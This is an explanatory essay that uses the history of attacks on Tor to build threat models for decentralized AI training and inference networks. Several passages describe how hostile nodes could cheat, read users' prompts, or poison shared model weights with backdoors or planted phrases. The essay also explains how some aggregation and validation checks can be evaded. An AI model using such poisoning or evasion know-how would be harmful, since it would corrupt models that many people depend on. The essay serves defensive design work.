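# Hostile Nodes in Decentralized AI Training and Inference, and What Attacks on Tor Teach About Them

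## How Tor and decentralized AI networks work

Decentralized AI training and inference use computers that belong to many separate owners and exchange data over the ordinary internet. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is using the finished model to answer prompts. Most large models are trained in data centres that one company owns or rents. Decentralized projects try to do the same work on hardware that outsiders contribute, often for payment. Some of these outsiders may cheat to collect the payment, spy on the data that passes through their machines, or sabotage the model.

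Tor, a volunteer network that hides which websites its users visit, has had a similar problem for two decades. Roger Dingledine, Nick Mathewson and Paul Syverson published its design in 2004, and its maintainers have since caught many hostile volunteers and documented a good number of the cases. Builders of AI networks have a much shorter record of their own, so they can learn from Tor's if they keep track of how the two kinds of network differ.

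A *node* is one computer, or one tightly linked group of computers, that takes part in a network under a single identity. An *operator* is the person or organisation that controls one or more nodes. Someone who uses two gaming PCs to join a public training run hosted by the company Pluralis is one operator with two nodes. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, each machine presents a token from the contributor's account at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Machines with the same token count toward the same contributor, so the link between the two PCs is visible. An operator who used two accounts would look like two people.

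### A path through Tor

Tor's nodes, called relays, are computers that volunteers run to pass on encrypted traffic. When someone opens a web page through Tor, their Tor software chooses three relays, a guard, a middle and an exit, and sets up a separate encryption key with each. It wraps every request in three layers of encryption. The guard removes the outer layer and passes the request to the middle relay, which removes the next layer and passes it to the exit. The exit removes the last layer and contacts the website. The reply returns along the same path. Each relay adds a layer of encryption, and only the user's software can remove all three.

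What an operator can learn depends on the relay's position. The guard's operator can see the user's internet address and the address of the middle relay, but not the website or the content. The middle's operator can see only the other two relays. The exit's operator can see the website, and also the content if the site does not use HTTPS encryption, but not the user's address. No single relay can link a user to a website, but an operator who runs both the guard and the exit on a path often can, by matching the timing and volume of traffic at the two ends. Much of Tor's design therefore concerns which relays get picked for each position.

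Tor's software keeps the same guard for months instead of drawing a new one for each path. If hostile operators hold 2% of guard capacity, a user who draws one guard has a 2% chance of getting a hostile one, while a user who draws a hundred times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one.

Tor's software gets its list of relays from the directory authorities, a handful of servers (nine in recent years) run by different trusted people and organisations. A new relay sends the authorities a signed description of itself with its address, keys and bandwidth, and each authority tests whether it can reach the relay. Once an hour the authorities exchange votes on which relays are valid and which are fast and stable enough to serve as guards. They combine the votes by majority and sign the result, which Tor calls the consensus. Users' software accepts a consensus only if more than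 half of the authorities have signed it. Anyone can therefore add a relay without permission, but a majority of the authorities can remove it from the list within an hour or so.

The consensus also assigns each relay a *consensus weight*, and users' software picks relays at random in proportion to it. A relay with a weight of 20,000, in a pool of eligible relays whose weights add up to 1,000,000, gets about 2% of the picks for that position. A further adjustment saves scarce exit relays for the exit position. Some of the authorities run scanners that download files through the relays to measure their speed, and the weight is based on the median of these measurements. This spreads the load sensibly, but it also lets an operator with enough money for bandwidth buy a share of Tor's traffic.

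In a *Sybil attack*, one operator poses as many independent nodes to gain influence. In Tor, one person could rent 200 servers from different hosting firms and register each as a relay with a different contact address. Because Tor weights relays by bandwidth, splitting the same bandwidth among 200 identities brings in no extra traffic, but it hides the common ownership. Tor asks operators to declare which of their relays belong together, and the software never puts two relays from the same declared group, or two with neighbouring internet addresses, on the same path. An attacker can avoid both rules by using servers with scattered addresses and not declaring that they belong together.

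### Training a full copy of a model

A Tor relay moves data without changing what it means, and if a middle relay garbles the traffic, an integrity check at the end of the path fails. An AI node computes a new result, and the obvious way to check that result is to redo the work, which defeats the purpose of handing it out. How serious this problem is depends on which of four jobs the node does.

In the most direct form of decentralized training, every node holds the whole model. At the start of a round it has the current shared weights, θ, and a portion of text to train on. It trains alone for a number of steps and ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ. It then sends back the difference, its *pseudo-gradient*:

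Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The nodes average the n pseudo-gradients of the round and move the shared weights by the result, with a step size α:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

new θ = θ − αΔ

In a simple example, a single weight starts at 0.50, the step size is 1, and three nodes end their solo training at 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, which average 0.04, so the new shared weight is 0.46. If the third node instead reports a made-up value of −0.90, the average becomes −0.27 and the weight on every node becomes 0.77. The third node is then a *Byzantine node*, one that may behave in any way, including lying and colluding with others.

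Nodes train alone for many steps between exchanges because home and office connections are far too slow to share updates at every step. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, or weights, that strangers' machines trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Each node was a cluster of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. It trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, then compressed its pseudo-gradient more than 146-fold and posted it to online storage that all the others could read. The exchange took 70 seconds on average. A *validator*, a node that checks or scores the work of other nodes, chose up to 20 submissions to merge per round. On average, about 24 nodes submitted and the validator merged 17 of the submissions.

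Everyone in the run depends on the pseudo-gradients accepted from other nodes, because every node applies the same average to its own copy of the model. Anyone who uses the model after the run depends on them too.

### Holding some layers of a split model

A node that holds a full copy of a model needs a large machine. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz estimates that renting one Covenant-72B node costs about $50 an hour and concludes that almost nobody could join, even if the rules allowed it. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, builds the rival design, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. That design, *pipeline parallelism*, splits a model's layers among nodes that pass intermediate results to one another. A single graphics card can then be a node, at about $1.25 an hour in Cruz's example.

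*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pluralis system of the same name. Machines called trainers hold the training text but no weights. A trainer sends a piece of text to a node with the first group of layers, which returns *activations*, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. The trainer forwards these to a node with the second group, and so on until the last group produces a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. The trainer then goes through the same nodes in reverse order, sending each one its earlier input and a gradient that shows how its output should have differed. The node computes corrections to its own layers, keeps those corrections, and returns a gradient for the layers before it.

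Nodes in this design depend on each other more than nodes that hold full copies of the model. Later layers compute on whatever activations arrive, and earlier layers learn from whatever gradients come back. Nodes with the same layers also average their weights every 20 steps. In the Pluralis-8B run, outside contributors sent their weights into that average, but only Pluralis's own nodes did the merging, because a contributor who dropped out halfway would have spoiled part of the result. The run also relied on other Pluralis machines, including one that admitted new nodes. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. No participant was meant to hold the complete model. An earlier open run by Pluralis drew more than 1,700 consumer cards for a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

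In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened its system, IOTA, to anyone who wanted to join, with a 15-billion-parameter model split into five pieces. The system collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks, and Cruz does not separate the two causes. The team went back to a model a tenth of the size for most of the following year. In mid-2026, its Orion-100B run split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 pieces, with three copies of each, on 48 rented cards in five American data centres. The team stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it tested the infrastructure but did not produce a finished model. Letting strangers join is still planned.

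### Writing rollouts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt many problems, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. Producing rollouts takes far more computation than learning from them, and the machines that produce them don't need to exchange data with one another, so scattered computers are well suited to producing them.

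Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announced a run of this kind in 2025 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Each rollout worker receives the latest weights and a set of mathematics or programming problems, then returns its rollouts and the rewards it has computed for them. Separate training nodes learn from these and send out new weights. The company's own experiments had found no loss of quality when workers ran a model four updates out of date, so a slow connection does little harm. Four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, are enough to take part. Prime Intellect checks the workers' computation before the training nodes use the rollouts.

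### Answering users' prompts

In decentralized inference, a node receives a prompt and returns the model's answer. The user relies on the answer directly, but normally receives only the text, with no sign of which model wrote it. The node's operator can also read the prompt unless the network takes special precautions. In Tor, only the operator of the exit relay can read what a user sends, and only when the connection to the site is unencrypted.

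Gonka is a decentralized AI network whose hosts run the models on their own machines. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain together) records balances and cryptographic evidence that the hosts did the work. Anastasia Matveeva, one of Gonka's creators, reported in *A Decentralized Network for High Efficiency AI Compute* (2026) that the network had more than 4,000 graphics processors across 26 countries in April 2026.

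### Who may join, and what is running in late 2026

A network is *permissionless* if anyone who meets the technical conditions can join, and *whitelisted* if only approved participants can. The early full-copy runs were whitelisted. INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's first large run, used at most 14 approved nodes. Psyche, the network of the AI company Nous Research, also used a whitelist for its Consilience model. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes a plan to screen compute providers centrally during the test phase and open up later. Covenant-72B was permissionless. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* invited anyone in the world to take part, though in practice participants needed the eight B200 chips.

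| Run or network | When | Size | What outside nodes do | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10B parameters | train full copies | whitelisted |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40B | train full copies | whitelisted |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32B | write rollouts | permissionless |
| Covenant-72B | from September 2025 | 72B | train full copies | permissionless |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026, 40 days | 8.6B | hold some layers | permissionless |
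| Orion-100B | mid-2026, 2 days | 100B | none; the team rented the cards | closed |
| Teutonic-I | June–August 2026 | 8.6B, marketed as 10B | train rival full models | permissionless |
| Gonka | April 2026 figure | 4,000+ processors | answer prompts | permissionless |

Several of these projects are still active. Pluralis regularly hosts public runs, and its *What is Agora?* lists a systems test called Pluralis-13B, on 62.4 billion tokens, for September 2026. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Psyche's move from Consilience to several smaller runs in parallel, and its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that 24 Psyche nodes did the final training of a 36-billion-parameter model. Psyche's *coordinator*, the party or software that assigns work and keeps the official state of the run, is a program on a blockchain. Macrocosmos had a small open training network, Train at Home, running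 in mid-2026. Gensyn used to host swarms of volunteers for reinforcement learning but has shelved them. In November 2026 its documentation listed its RL Swarm software as archived and stated that no official swarms were running.

These projects are small compared with those of the main AI companies. In March 2026, Jack Clark estimated in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, while a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimated that frontier training used about a thousand times as much total computation as decentralized training, but its tally did not yet include Covenant-72B. An October 2026 survey by the Decentralization Research Center found that frontier-scale training was still concentrated, but that working alternatives existed in almost every other area except chip manufacturing.

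The largest change of 2026 was at Bittensor, the network where Covenant-72B was trained. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency and divides its work into "subnets". Covenant AI left on 9 April. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets and retiring their infrastructure on his own. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. By June the subnet that had trained Covenant-72B was hosting a different contest. *Teutonic-I 10B*, a technical report from Dendrite Holdings with Steeves as first author, describes how participants downloaded the current best model, trained it however they liked, and submitted a complete replacement, which became the new best model if it was reliably better. In 70 days the contest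 compared 2,163 submissions, and 203 of them became the best model.

If Dare's account is right, one person could shut down a training project on a permissionless network. Tor's directory authorities can also remove any relay, but only if a majority of them agree.

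## Writing the threat model: what hostile nodes can gain and damage

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they can do, and which attacks the designers intend to stop. Anyone who runs or evaluates an AI network made of strangers' computers needs one before choosing defences. For example, a check that catches nodes doing no work won't catch a node that does its work correctly but copies every prompt.

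### How Tor's threat model aged

Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson set out Tor's first threat model in their 2004 design paper, *Tor*. They assumed an attacker who can watch some fraction of the network's traffic, create, alter, delete or delay traffic, run relays, and break into some fraction of other people's relays. They left out an attacker who can watch the whole network, because no practical system fast enough for web browsing protects against one. They also accepted that anyone watching both ends of a connection can link the two. They aimed to keep attackers from working out where to watch.

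By a simple estimate, an attacker who runs m of the network's N relays controls both ends of the path for at most (m/N)² of the traffic. For a quarter of the relays, that is about 6%.

Two parts of this model did not last. One was the assumption that the people running the directory servers would filter out most hostile relays. In May 2004 Tor had 32 relays, and an administrator had to approve each new one. Tor later let anyone join, and by February 2016 it had about 7,000 relays, according to *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (Winter, Ensafi and colleagues, 2016).

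The other was the (m/N)² estimate, which leaves out interference with traffic. Dingledine and colleagues did expect attackers to interfere, and warned that they could draw more traffic by making other relays less reliable. Perry (2023), in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol*, explains how much hostile relays can gain by interfering. A hostile guard puts a hidden mark on a path, and a hostile exit looks for it. If the mark doesn't arrive, the path fails before the user has loaded anything, and the user's software tries others until it finds one with hostile relays at both ends. Anyone with a hostile guard is then fully exposed, so the share of traffic the attacker can link rises from (c/n)² to c/n, where c/n is the hostile share of capacity. For an attacker with a quarter of the capacity, that is a rise from about 6% to 25%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a mark of this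 kind on the live network and helped the FBI identify Tor users. Tor's developers closed that channel and have built a new encryption scheme against the most serious version of the attack. Such attacks are rare in practice. Perry cites a study of 136 court cases in which users' own mistakes were the main way investigators unmasked them.

AI networks are now also moving from approved participants to open participation. A threat model written for the 14 approved nodes of INTELLECT-1 would be wrong for a run that anyone can join. A threat model is never quite finished, and the Tor Project's *Threat Model* still carries a note that large parts are missing.

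### Five questions for any network of strangers

Perry asks Tor's developers to analyse every suspected attack in the same order: what the attacker can do and wants to achieve, what they watch and alter, how many users the attack affects, how long it lasts, and whether anyone would notice. The same list suits AI networks if it also includes a question about how to recognise honest work.

| Question | Tor | Inference | Training |
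|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | Users' identities or money; a slower network | Pay for work not done; users' prompts | Pay for work not done; a damaged or backdoored model |
| What can they see? | One end of a connection, or both with a guard and an exit | The prompt and the answer | Usually only public text and weights |
| What can they change? | Unencrypted traffic at the exit | The answer, and the model that writes it | The shared weights |
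| Who suffers, and for how long? | Users of that relay, while they use it | The user who asked | Everyone who uses the model, until someone repairs it |
| How can others recognise correct behaviour? | The data arrives unchanged | Rerunning the same model gives nearly the same result | No single right answer; others can test whether an update helps |

### What the attacker wants

The Tor Project lists four goals an attacker might have: revealing who Tor's users are, stealing from them, disrupting the network, and weakening the Tor Project itself. Tor does not pay relay operators, so nobody sets up a fake relay to earn a fee. An attacker has to pay for servers and then get something from the users, as thieves did in 2020 when they went after cryptocurrency through Tor exits.

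Paid networks also attract people who want the reward without doing the work. One of them, io.net, pays people to make their graphics processors (GPUs) available to customers. In April 2024 its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The cheats wanted a share of a planned giveaway of the company's token. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that recent reports had put the network at more than half a million nodes, of which io.net's tests at first verified 120,000.

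Winter and colleagues thought Tor was fairly safe from this kind of inflation, because an operator has to pay for the bandwidth and computing power of every relay they run. Faking an AI node is cheaper than running a Tor relay if nobody gives the node real work.

*NanoZK* (2026), a proposal for proving which model wrote an answer, covers dishonest providers that might save computation by running a cheaper model than the one they advertise, running the right model at lower numerical precision, or returning a stored reply.

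*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) lists the equivalents for training. Every node can read the others' pseudo-gradients, so a lazy node can copy one and post it as its own. It can also register several times and submit the same work under each name.

Unlike a cheat, who tries to avoid the computation, a saboteur who wants to plant a backdoor will willingly do all of it properly, apart from the hidden part. Proof that a node did a lot of work therefore stops cheats but does little to stop saboteurs.

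Some nodes do damage that their operators didn't intend. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in February that the people behind Kimwolf, a network of hacked devices, had tried to add 700,000 of them as nodes to I2P, an anonymity network similar to Tor. Successful connections on I2P dropped sharply, and the hackers wrote that the disruption was an accident. Winter and colleagues found what looked like hacked machines running Tor relays, perhaps in a misguided attempt to help the network grow. Lidin and colleagues warn that participants in paid training may submit faulty updates while trying in good faith to raise their earnings. Someone else may also control an honest owner's computer. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes poorly secured machines as a way for outsiders to insert backdoors into a shared model. A threat model should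 therefore define a hostile node by what it does, whatever its owner intends.

### What a node can see

The most serious threat in Tor is a relay that records traffic while forwarding it correctly. It undermines the anonymity Tor exists to provide, and it passes every test of its behaviour. Much of Tor's design therefore limits what any one relay can learn instead of trying to catch relays that record traffic.

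The same threat matters for inference, where the node normally needs the prompt in readable form. NanoZK's threat model assumes that users trust the provider with the full text of the prompt but do not trust it to run the right model. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) describes the same exposure at commercial AI services, which receive prompts word for word and may store them. Users of those services at least know which company has the prompt and can hold it to a contract, whereas a node in a permissionless network may be anonymous. Splitting the model among nodes helps somewhat because the later nodes typically see only activations or the final output, as *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes. Activations can still reveal a good deal about the prompt.

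Spying matters much less in training when the data and the weights are public. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on a public dataset of web text, its developers released intermediate and final versions of the model, and participants could read one another's pseudo-gradients. A spy who joined would have learned very little that wasn't available for download.

That changes if the participants train on private data, because shared updates can leak information about that data (*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, 2026). It also changes in the Pluralis design, where no participant is supposed to obtain the whole model, but an operator with enough identities could try to collect all the pieces.

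### What a node can change, and how long the harm lasts

A hostile exit can alter unencrypted traffic, and a user who loses money or anonymity this way may never get it back. But the damage does not spread to other users. Tor's software regularly switches to new paths, and once the directory authorities remove the relay, the network works as it did before. Relays also delete the temporary keys for each path, so an attacker who later breaks into a relay cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

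Similarly, in inference, a node that swaps in a weaker model gives its user a worse answer but does not affect users on honest nodes. The damage lasts longer if the user builds on the answer, for instance by putting its code into a product.

A bad training update changes the weights that all nodes share. In the earlier three-node example, one made-up value moved the shared weight to 0.77, when honest work would have moved it to 0.46. Every honest node then starts the next round from 0.77. Removing the hostile node at that point does not correct the weight, and all later updates build on it.

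Further training can sometimes repair the damage. In *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), honest models picked up a planted arithmetic error despite a filter, then unlearned it after about 50 rounds. A backdoor is harder to remove because its trigger almost never appears in ordinary training text, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the weights that carry it. Once people have downloaded the finished model, no coordinator can fix their copies.

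### How others can recognise correct behaviour

A relay does its job correctly only if the data comes out as it went in. With an HTTPS site, the user's browser checks this with very little computation. It verifies that it is talking to the real site and rejects data altered on the way, so the user does not need to trust the exit. Volunteers can also test exits by using each one to fetch a page whose contents they already know. Winter and colleagues found 251 malicious exits in 18 months with tests of this kind. Traffic without HTTPS remains vulnerable, and the 2020 thieves relied on it.

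Inference also has a correct result, at least roughly. The same model with the same prompt, settings and random choices should produce nearly the same numbers, although different chips round them slightly differently. The simplest check is to run the model again, which takes a lot of computation. The user sees only text and has no equivalent of the browser's HTTPS check that takes little computation.

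A training update has no single right value. In the example, the honest pseudo-gradients were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, and they differed because the nodes had trained on different text. If a hostile node had sent 0.05, nobody could have identified it as hostile from the number alone. Lidin and colleagues do not want every node to do the same computation, because a participant who trains on more data than required may send a better update. Their validator measures whether an update lowers the model's error on a sample of text. This test exposes useless work quickly, but an update can pass it and still contain a backdoor that the sample never triggers.

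### What a quarter of the network buys

Hostile operators have held about a quarter of Tor's exit capacity more than once. The Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* of 2020 put one group at about 23%, and The Record's *Thousands of Tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year* (2021) reported a peak of 27% in February 2021. At that level, roughly one exit connection in four passes through a hostile relay. HTTPS protected the contents of most of these connections, and the 2020 group targeted a few cryptocurrency sites and left almost all other traffic alone.

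In an inference network that sends each prompt to a random node, an attacker who runs a quarter of the nodes likewise sees one prompt in four. Far more than a quarter of users are exposed, because someone who sends ten prompts has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reaching a hostile node at least once. Tor uses long-lasting guards to address the same problem.

In reinforcement learning, a defender cannot assume that hostile nodes can do damage only in proportion to their share of the network. Blagoev and colleagues made one node in four hostile, and within about 40 rounds of training nearly all of the honest nodes' answers contained a phrase that it had planted. The reward went to the whole answer, so the honest models learned the phrase along with the correct solution. The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and no defences were switched on. When every node answered the same questions,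 the attack failed if the share of hostile nodes was very low.

### How many hostile nodes each design can tolerate

Tor fails to protect a user mainly when the relays at both ends of the user's path are hostile. Each additional hostile relay makes that slightly more likely for everyone, so Tor's protection weakens gradually rather than failing suddenly at some threshold share of hostile relays.

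Most rules for merging training updates safely do have such a threshold, because they work only if hostile nodes are a minority. If the three nodes' values are 0.06, 0.03 and −0.90, taking the median instead of the average gives 0.03, and the made-up value does no harm. If two of the three nodes send −0.90, the median is −0.90. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* describes it as an open question whether the guarantees behind such rules hold for large language models, even with an honest majority.

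A hostile minority across the whole network can still be a majority among the nodes holding one part of the model. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check models split among nodes. It assumes that hostile nodes make up less than half of those holding each group of layers, and that honest nodes hold the first and last groups. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B layout had 16 pieces with three copies of each, so two hostile nodes holding the same piece would break the first assumption. If 12 of the 48 nodes were hostile and the software placed them at random, the chance of this happening to at least one piece would be about 99%.

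A threat model also needs a way to measure an attacker's share of the network. Tor uses bandwidth. If a merging rule gives every accepted update the same weight, the share depends on the number of identities, and an operator with many of them can become the majority. Covenant-72B merged up to 20 updates a round, so eleven nodes would have been a majority. They would have cost about $550 an hour, by Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per node, although their updates would also have had to score well enough for the validator to pick them.

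Both kinds of network also depend on a few parties that aren't checked the way ordinary nodes are. An attacker who controls more than half of Tor's directory authorities can list as many hostile relays as they like, and the Tor Project warns that attackers may bribe or intimidate the staff who look for bad relays. In an AI network, these parties are the coordinator and the validators, so the threat model has to cover them too.

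### Are volunteer computing and blockchains better precedents?

One could object that Tor is the wrong comparison because its relays only pass data along, while AI nodes perform computation. Two other kinds of network have long relied on strangers for computation. Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home, which began in 1999 and searched radio telescope recordings for signs of alien life, sent calculations to home computers. Blockchains have paid strangers to keep shared ledgers since Bitcoin began in 2009.

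The objection is largely right about checking work. Some SETI@home volunteers faked results to climb the project's rankings, and volunteer projects learned to give the same task to several computers and compare the answers. That experience is directly relevant to inference. It applies less well to training, because volunteer projects mostly hand out separate tasks with repeatable answers, and one bad result does not corrupt the tasks that follow. Volunteers also rarely handle confidential data.

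Blockchains are the better guide to payment. Bittensor's validators put up a deposit, called a stake, and can face penalties for dishonest scoring. But a blockchain works because every participant can recheck every transaction with little computation, and rechecking a training run takes far too much computation for that. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run that Lidin and colleagues describe, the blockchain recorded the scores and paid the participants, but the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of nodes whose updates counted. Lidin and colleagues expected to decentralize that step later.

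Deposits also work best against attackers who want money. A saboteur can accept a lost deposit as a cost of the attack, much as thieves on Tor kept paying for new exit relays after the directory authorities removed the old ones. Tor has faced patient, well-funded operators who treat nearly all users correctly, and it has dealt with many of them in public. Its record is most useful for deciding which operators to admit, limiting what they can read, and finding and removing hostile ones. It is much less useful for judging training updates.

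## Deciding who may join and what work each node gets

The damage a hostile operator can do depends largely on how much of a network's work passes through their nodes. A network can limit that share when it decides whom to admit and when it assigns jobs to nodes. Tor admits almost anyone and relies mainly on rules for how users' software picks relays. Some AI networks admit only a handful of approved participants, while others are open to anyone with a graphics card.

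### Why a network cannot count its operators

A network recognizes participants by their identities, usually cryptographic keys, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. John Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network without a central authority cannot stop one participant from posing as several, except under conditions that no large network meets.

Douceur assumed conditions that favor the defender, in which every message arrives and nobody can forge a signature. Even then, a network without a trusted agency can judge newcomers only by testing them or by asking existing members to vouch for them.

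A test can show that two identities are separate only if it demands something that one machine could not do alone. It also can't demand more than the weakest honest participant can deliver, so if that participant has one unit of computing power, an attacker with ten units can pass as ten nodes. The network must also test everyone at the same moment, or an attacker can use the same machine to pass as one node after another without limit. Storage is a partial exception, because the network can keep asking for random excerpts of the data it told each node to store. But a node that fills its disk with test data can't store much else.

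Vouching is weaker still, because if three existing members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities in can admit any number of others.

This undermines any defence that counts nodes. If a system tolerates a hostile fraction φ of nodes and each attacker runs *g* nodes, the number of attackers it can tolerate is only φ/*g* of the total number of nodes. For example, if each attacker runs five nodes, a merging rule that works while fewer than half of the nodes are hostile works only while the number of attackers is less than a tenth of the number of nodes.

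Douceur's result shows that an authority is necessary, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check newcomers by hand or in person, and then notice when a thief takes over an approved identity.

Some networks rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a network that identifies nodes by internet address and so depends on the bodies that hand out addresses. A network that identifies machines by a key built into the chip likewise depends on the chip's maker. Such a key can prove that two nodes use different chips, but not that the chips have different owners.

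### Tor's limits on addresses and its waiting times

Tor's directory authorities serve as a central authority, but they don't check who runs a relay. They use rules that make a Sybil attack more expensive or less rewarding.

In March 2007 a single internet address could host any number of Tor relays. Bauer and McCoy (2007), in *No more than one server per IP address*, proposed a small fixed limit, and Tor settled on two. The limit also burdened honest operators, because Tor's relay software can use only a fraction of a modern server's processor. To use the whole server, they had to run several relays on it and rent extra addresses, which are scarce. For this reason, *4 relays per IP address are allowed from now (Feb 2023) on* announced a limit of four. Georg (2023), in *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*, reported a rise to eight that June, as a stopgap until Tor finishes new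 relay software. Someone who wants to run 200 relays now needs 25 addresses, compared with 100 under the limit of two.

According to the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*, Tor does not put two relays from the same /16 block, a group of 65,536 addresses, on the same path. An attacker therefore needs servers in at least two blocks to control both ends of a path.

Tor also makes relays wait before they can serve as guards. *MirageFlow* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2024) puts the required uptime at typically 8 to 68 days, along with a minimum speed. The wait gives Tor's staff time to notice a suspicious group, and the attacker has to pay for servers during it. It doesn't show that the operator is honest, because fake nodes can behave well at first and attack later, as Yu (2008) observes of reputation systems generally in *SybilGuard*. The operators behind the 2014 attack on Tor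 waited, and their relays became guards.

An AI network could copy Tor's waiting period, but it would cost operators much more. Running a Covenant-72B node for eight days would cost about $9,600 at $50 an hour. A new Tor relay carries traffic as a middle relay while it waits, so its operator's money isn't wasted. An AI network could similarly give newcomers public prompts or tasks that are easy to recheck, and hold back private prompts until later.

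### Relay families

Many honest people run several relays and declare them as a group, which Tor calls a family. Tor has kept members of a family off the same path since 2004. Under the old scheme, two relays counted as family only if each listed the other. Without that condition, a hostile guard could list every honest relay as family. Users' software would then have to avoid those relays and complete the path with the attacker's own.

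The lists grew with the square of the family's size. In a family of 270 relays, each lists the 269 others, which makes 72,630 entries. *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)* (Mathewson, 2020) described the problem when family lists made up about 55% of the relay descriptions that users' software downloads. *Happy Families*, which Mathewson published as nickm (2025), put the figure at about 85% by 2025. Large operators eventually hit Tor's size limit on descriptions. According to *Upcoming Stabilization of Tor 0.4.9.x* (Alex, January 2026), they had to split their relays into several families, so two relays of one operator could end up on the same path.

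In the replacement, Happy Families, the operator creates one family key and uses it to sign a short certificate for each relay. The relay publishes the certificate in its own signed description, so nobody can join a family without the key or put a relay into one against its operator's will. A family of 270 relays now needs 270 certificates.

The first stable Tor version with Happy Families came out on 12 February 2026. Two months later, nusenu (2026), a volunteer who monitors relays, still counted about 170 operators running more than one relay on the old version. In June, nusenu announced in *relayor v26.2.0 is released* (2026) that relayor, a popular tool for configuring relays, would no longer write the old family lists. Sebastian Hahn, who helps run the directory authorities, objected that users with older software would lose the protection without warning. *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* (ahf,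 2026) said old versions would stop working after 1 September. Openwall (2026) carried the announcement of a September release in which the authorities reject the old series.

The rules have done little to help operators who warn about undeclared families. In the June dispute, nusenu wrote that the directory authorities had never acted against relays without proper family settings. Mathewson states that declaring a family remains voluntary under the new scheme. According to a Tor Project design document, the path rules protect users from an operator who follows the protocol but logs too much, and whose logs might leak, rather than from one who sets out to attack them.

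Declarations are still useful because they let people hunting for hostile relays set aside the large groups that honest operators have already declared. AI networks could also ask for public declarations, which would take an honest operator a few minutes. A coordinator could then avoid giving a task and its double-check to the same person, but it should not assume that undeclared nodes are independent.

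### Concentration without a hostile operator

Tor's rules limit what each address, block or family can do on one path, but they don't limit anyone's share of the whole network. *Who Carries Tor?* (Wang and Cho, 2026) measured one result of this. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, and traffic often crosses several on its way to a relay. Wang and Cho took routing records from 2015 to 2025, weighted each relay by its consensus weight, and estimated the share of traffic each carrier network could have seen.

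SURF, the Dutch research network, saw its share of Tor's exit traffic rise from almost nothing to 59% in January 2024, because a Dutch internet freedom charity had expanded from fewer than 20 relays to more than 300 in a network that SURF connects to the rest of the internet. The volunteered relays had created a point from which someone could watch most of Tor's exit traffic, though there is no suggestion that the charity or SURF did anything wrong. The share of SURF's own main carrier rose to 15%. On the entry side, no carrier has exceeded 8% since 2023. These figures are estimates from a limited number of observation points, and the method may overstate networks that both host relays and carry traffic.

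The charity's relays could cause this even if they were all in one declared family, because a path needs only one of them. Wang and Cho suggest placing new relays where they would most reduce the largest carrier's share, but haven't fully tested the idea.

AI networks whose operators rent machines face a similar risk. If ten seemingly independent operators rent from the same cloud company, an employee of that company, or a thief with its passwords, could reach all ten operators' machines. A coordinator that spreads work across operators should therefore also look at where the machines are hosted.

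### What it costs to join an AI network

The gates in use on AI networks weigh differently on honest newcomers and on attackers with money.

| Entry rule | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to a rich attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Free account, as at Pluralis | A few minutes | A few minutes for each extra identity |
| Whitelist, as for INTELLECT-1 | Finding someone to approve them; many never will | Deceiving the approver, or taking over an approved node |
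| Hardware minimum, as for Covenant-72B | About $50 an hour, out of reach for most people | The same for each identity, less any rewards earned |
| Registration fee, as on Bittensor | Payment before any earnings | The same for each identity |
| Deposit | Money tied up, and the risk of losing it through an honest fault | Little, unless someone catches the cheating |

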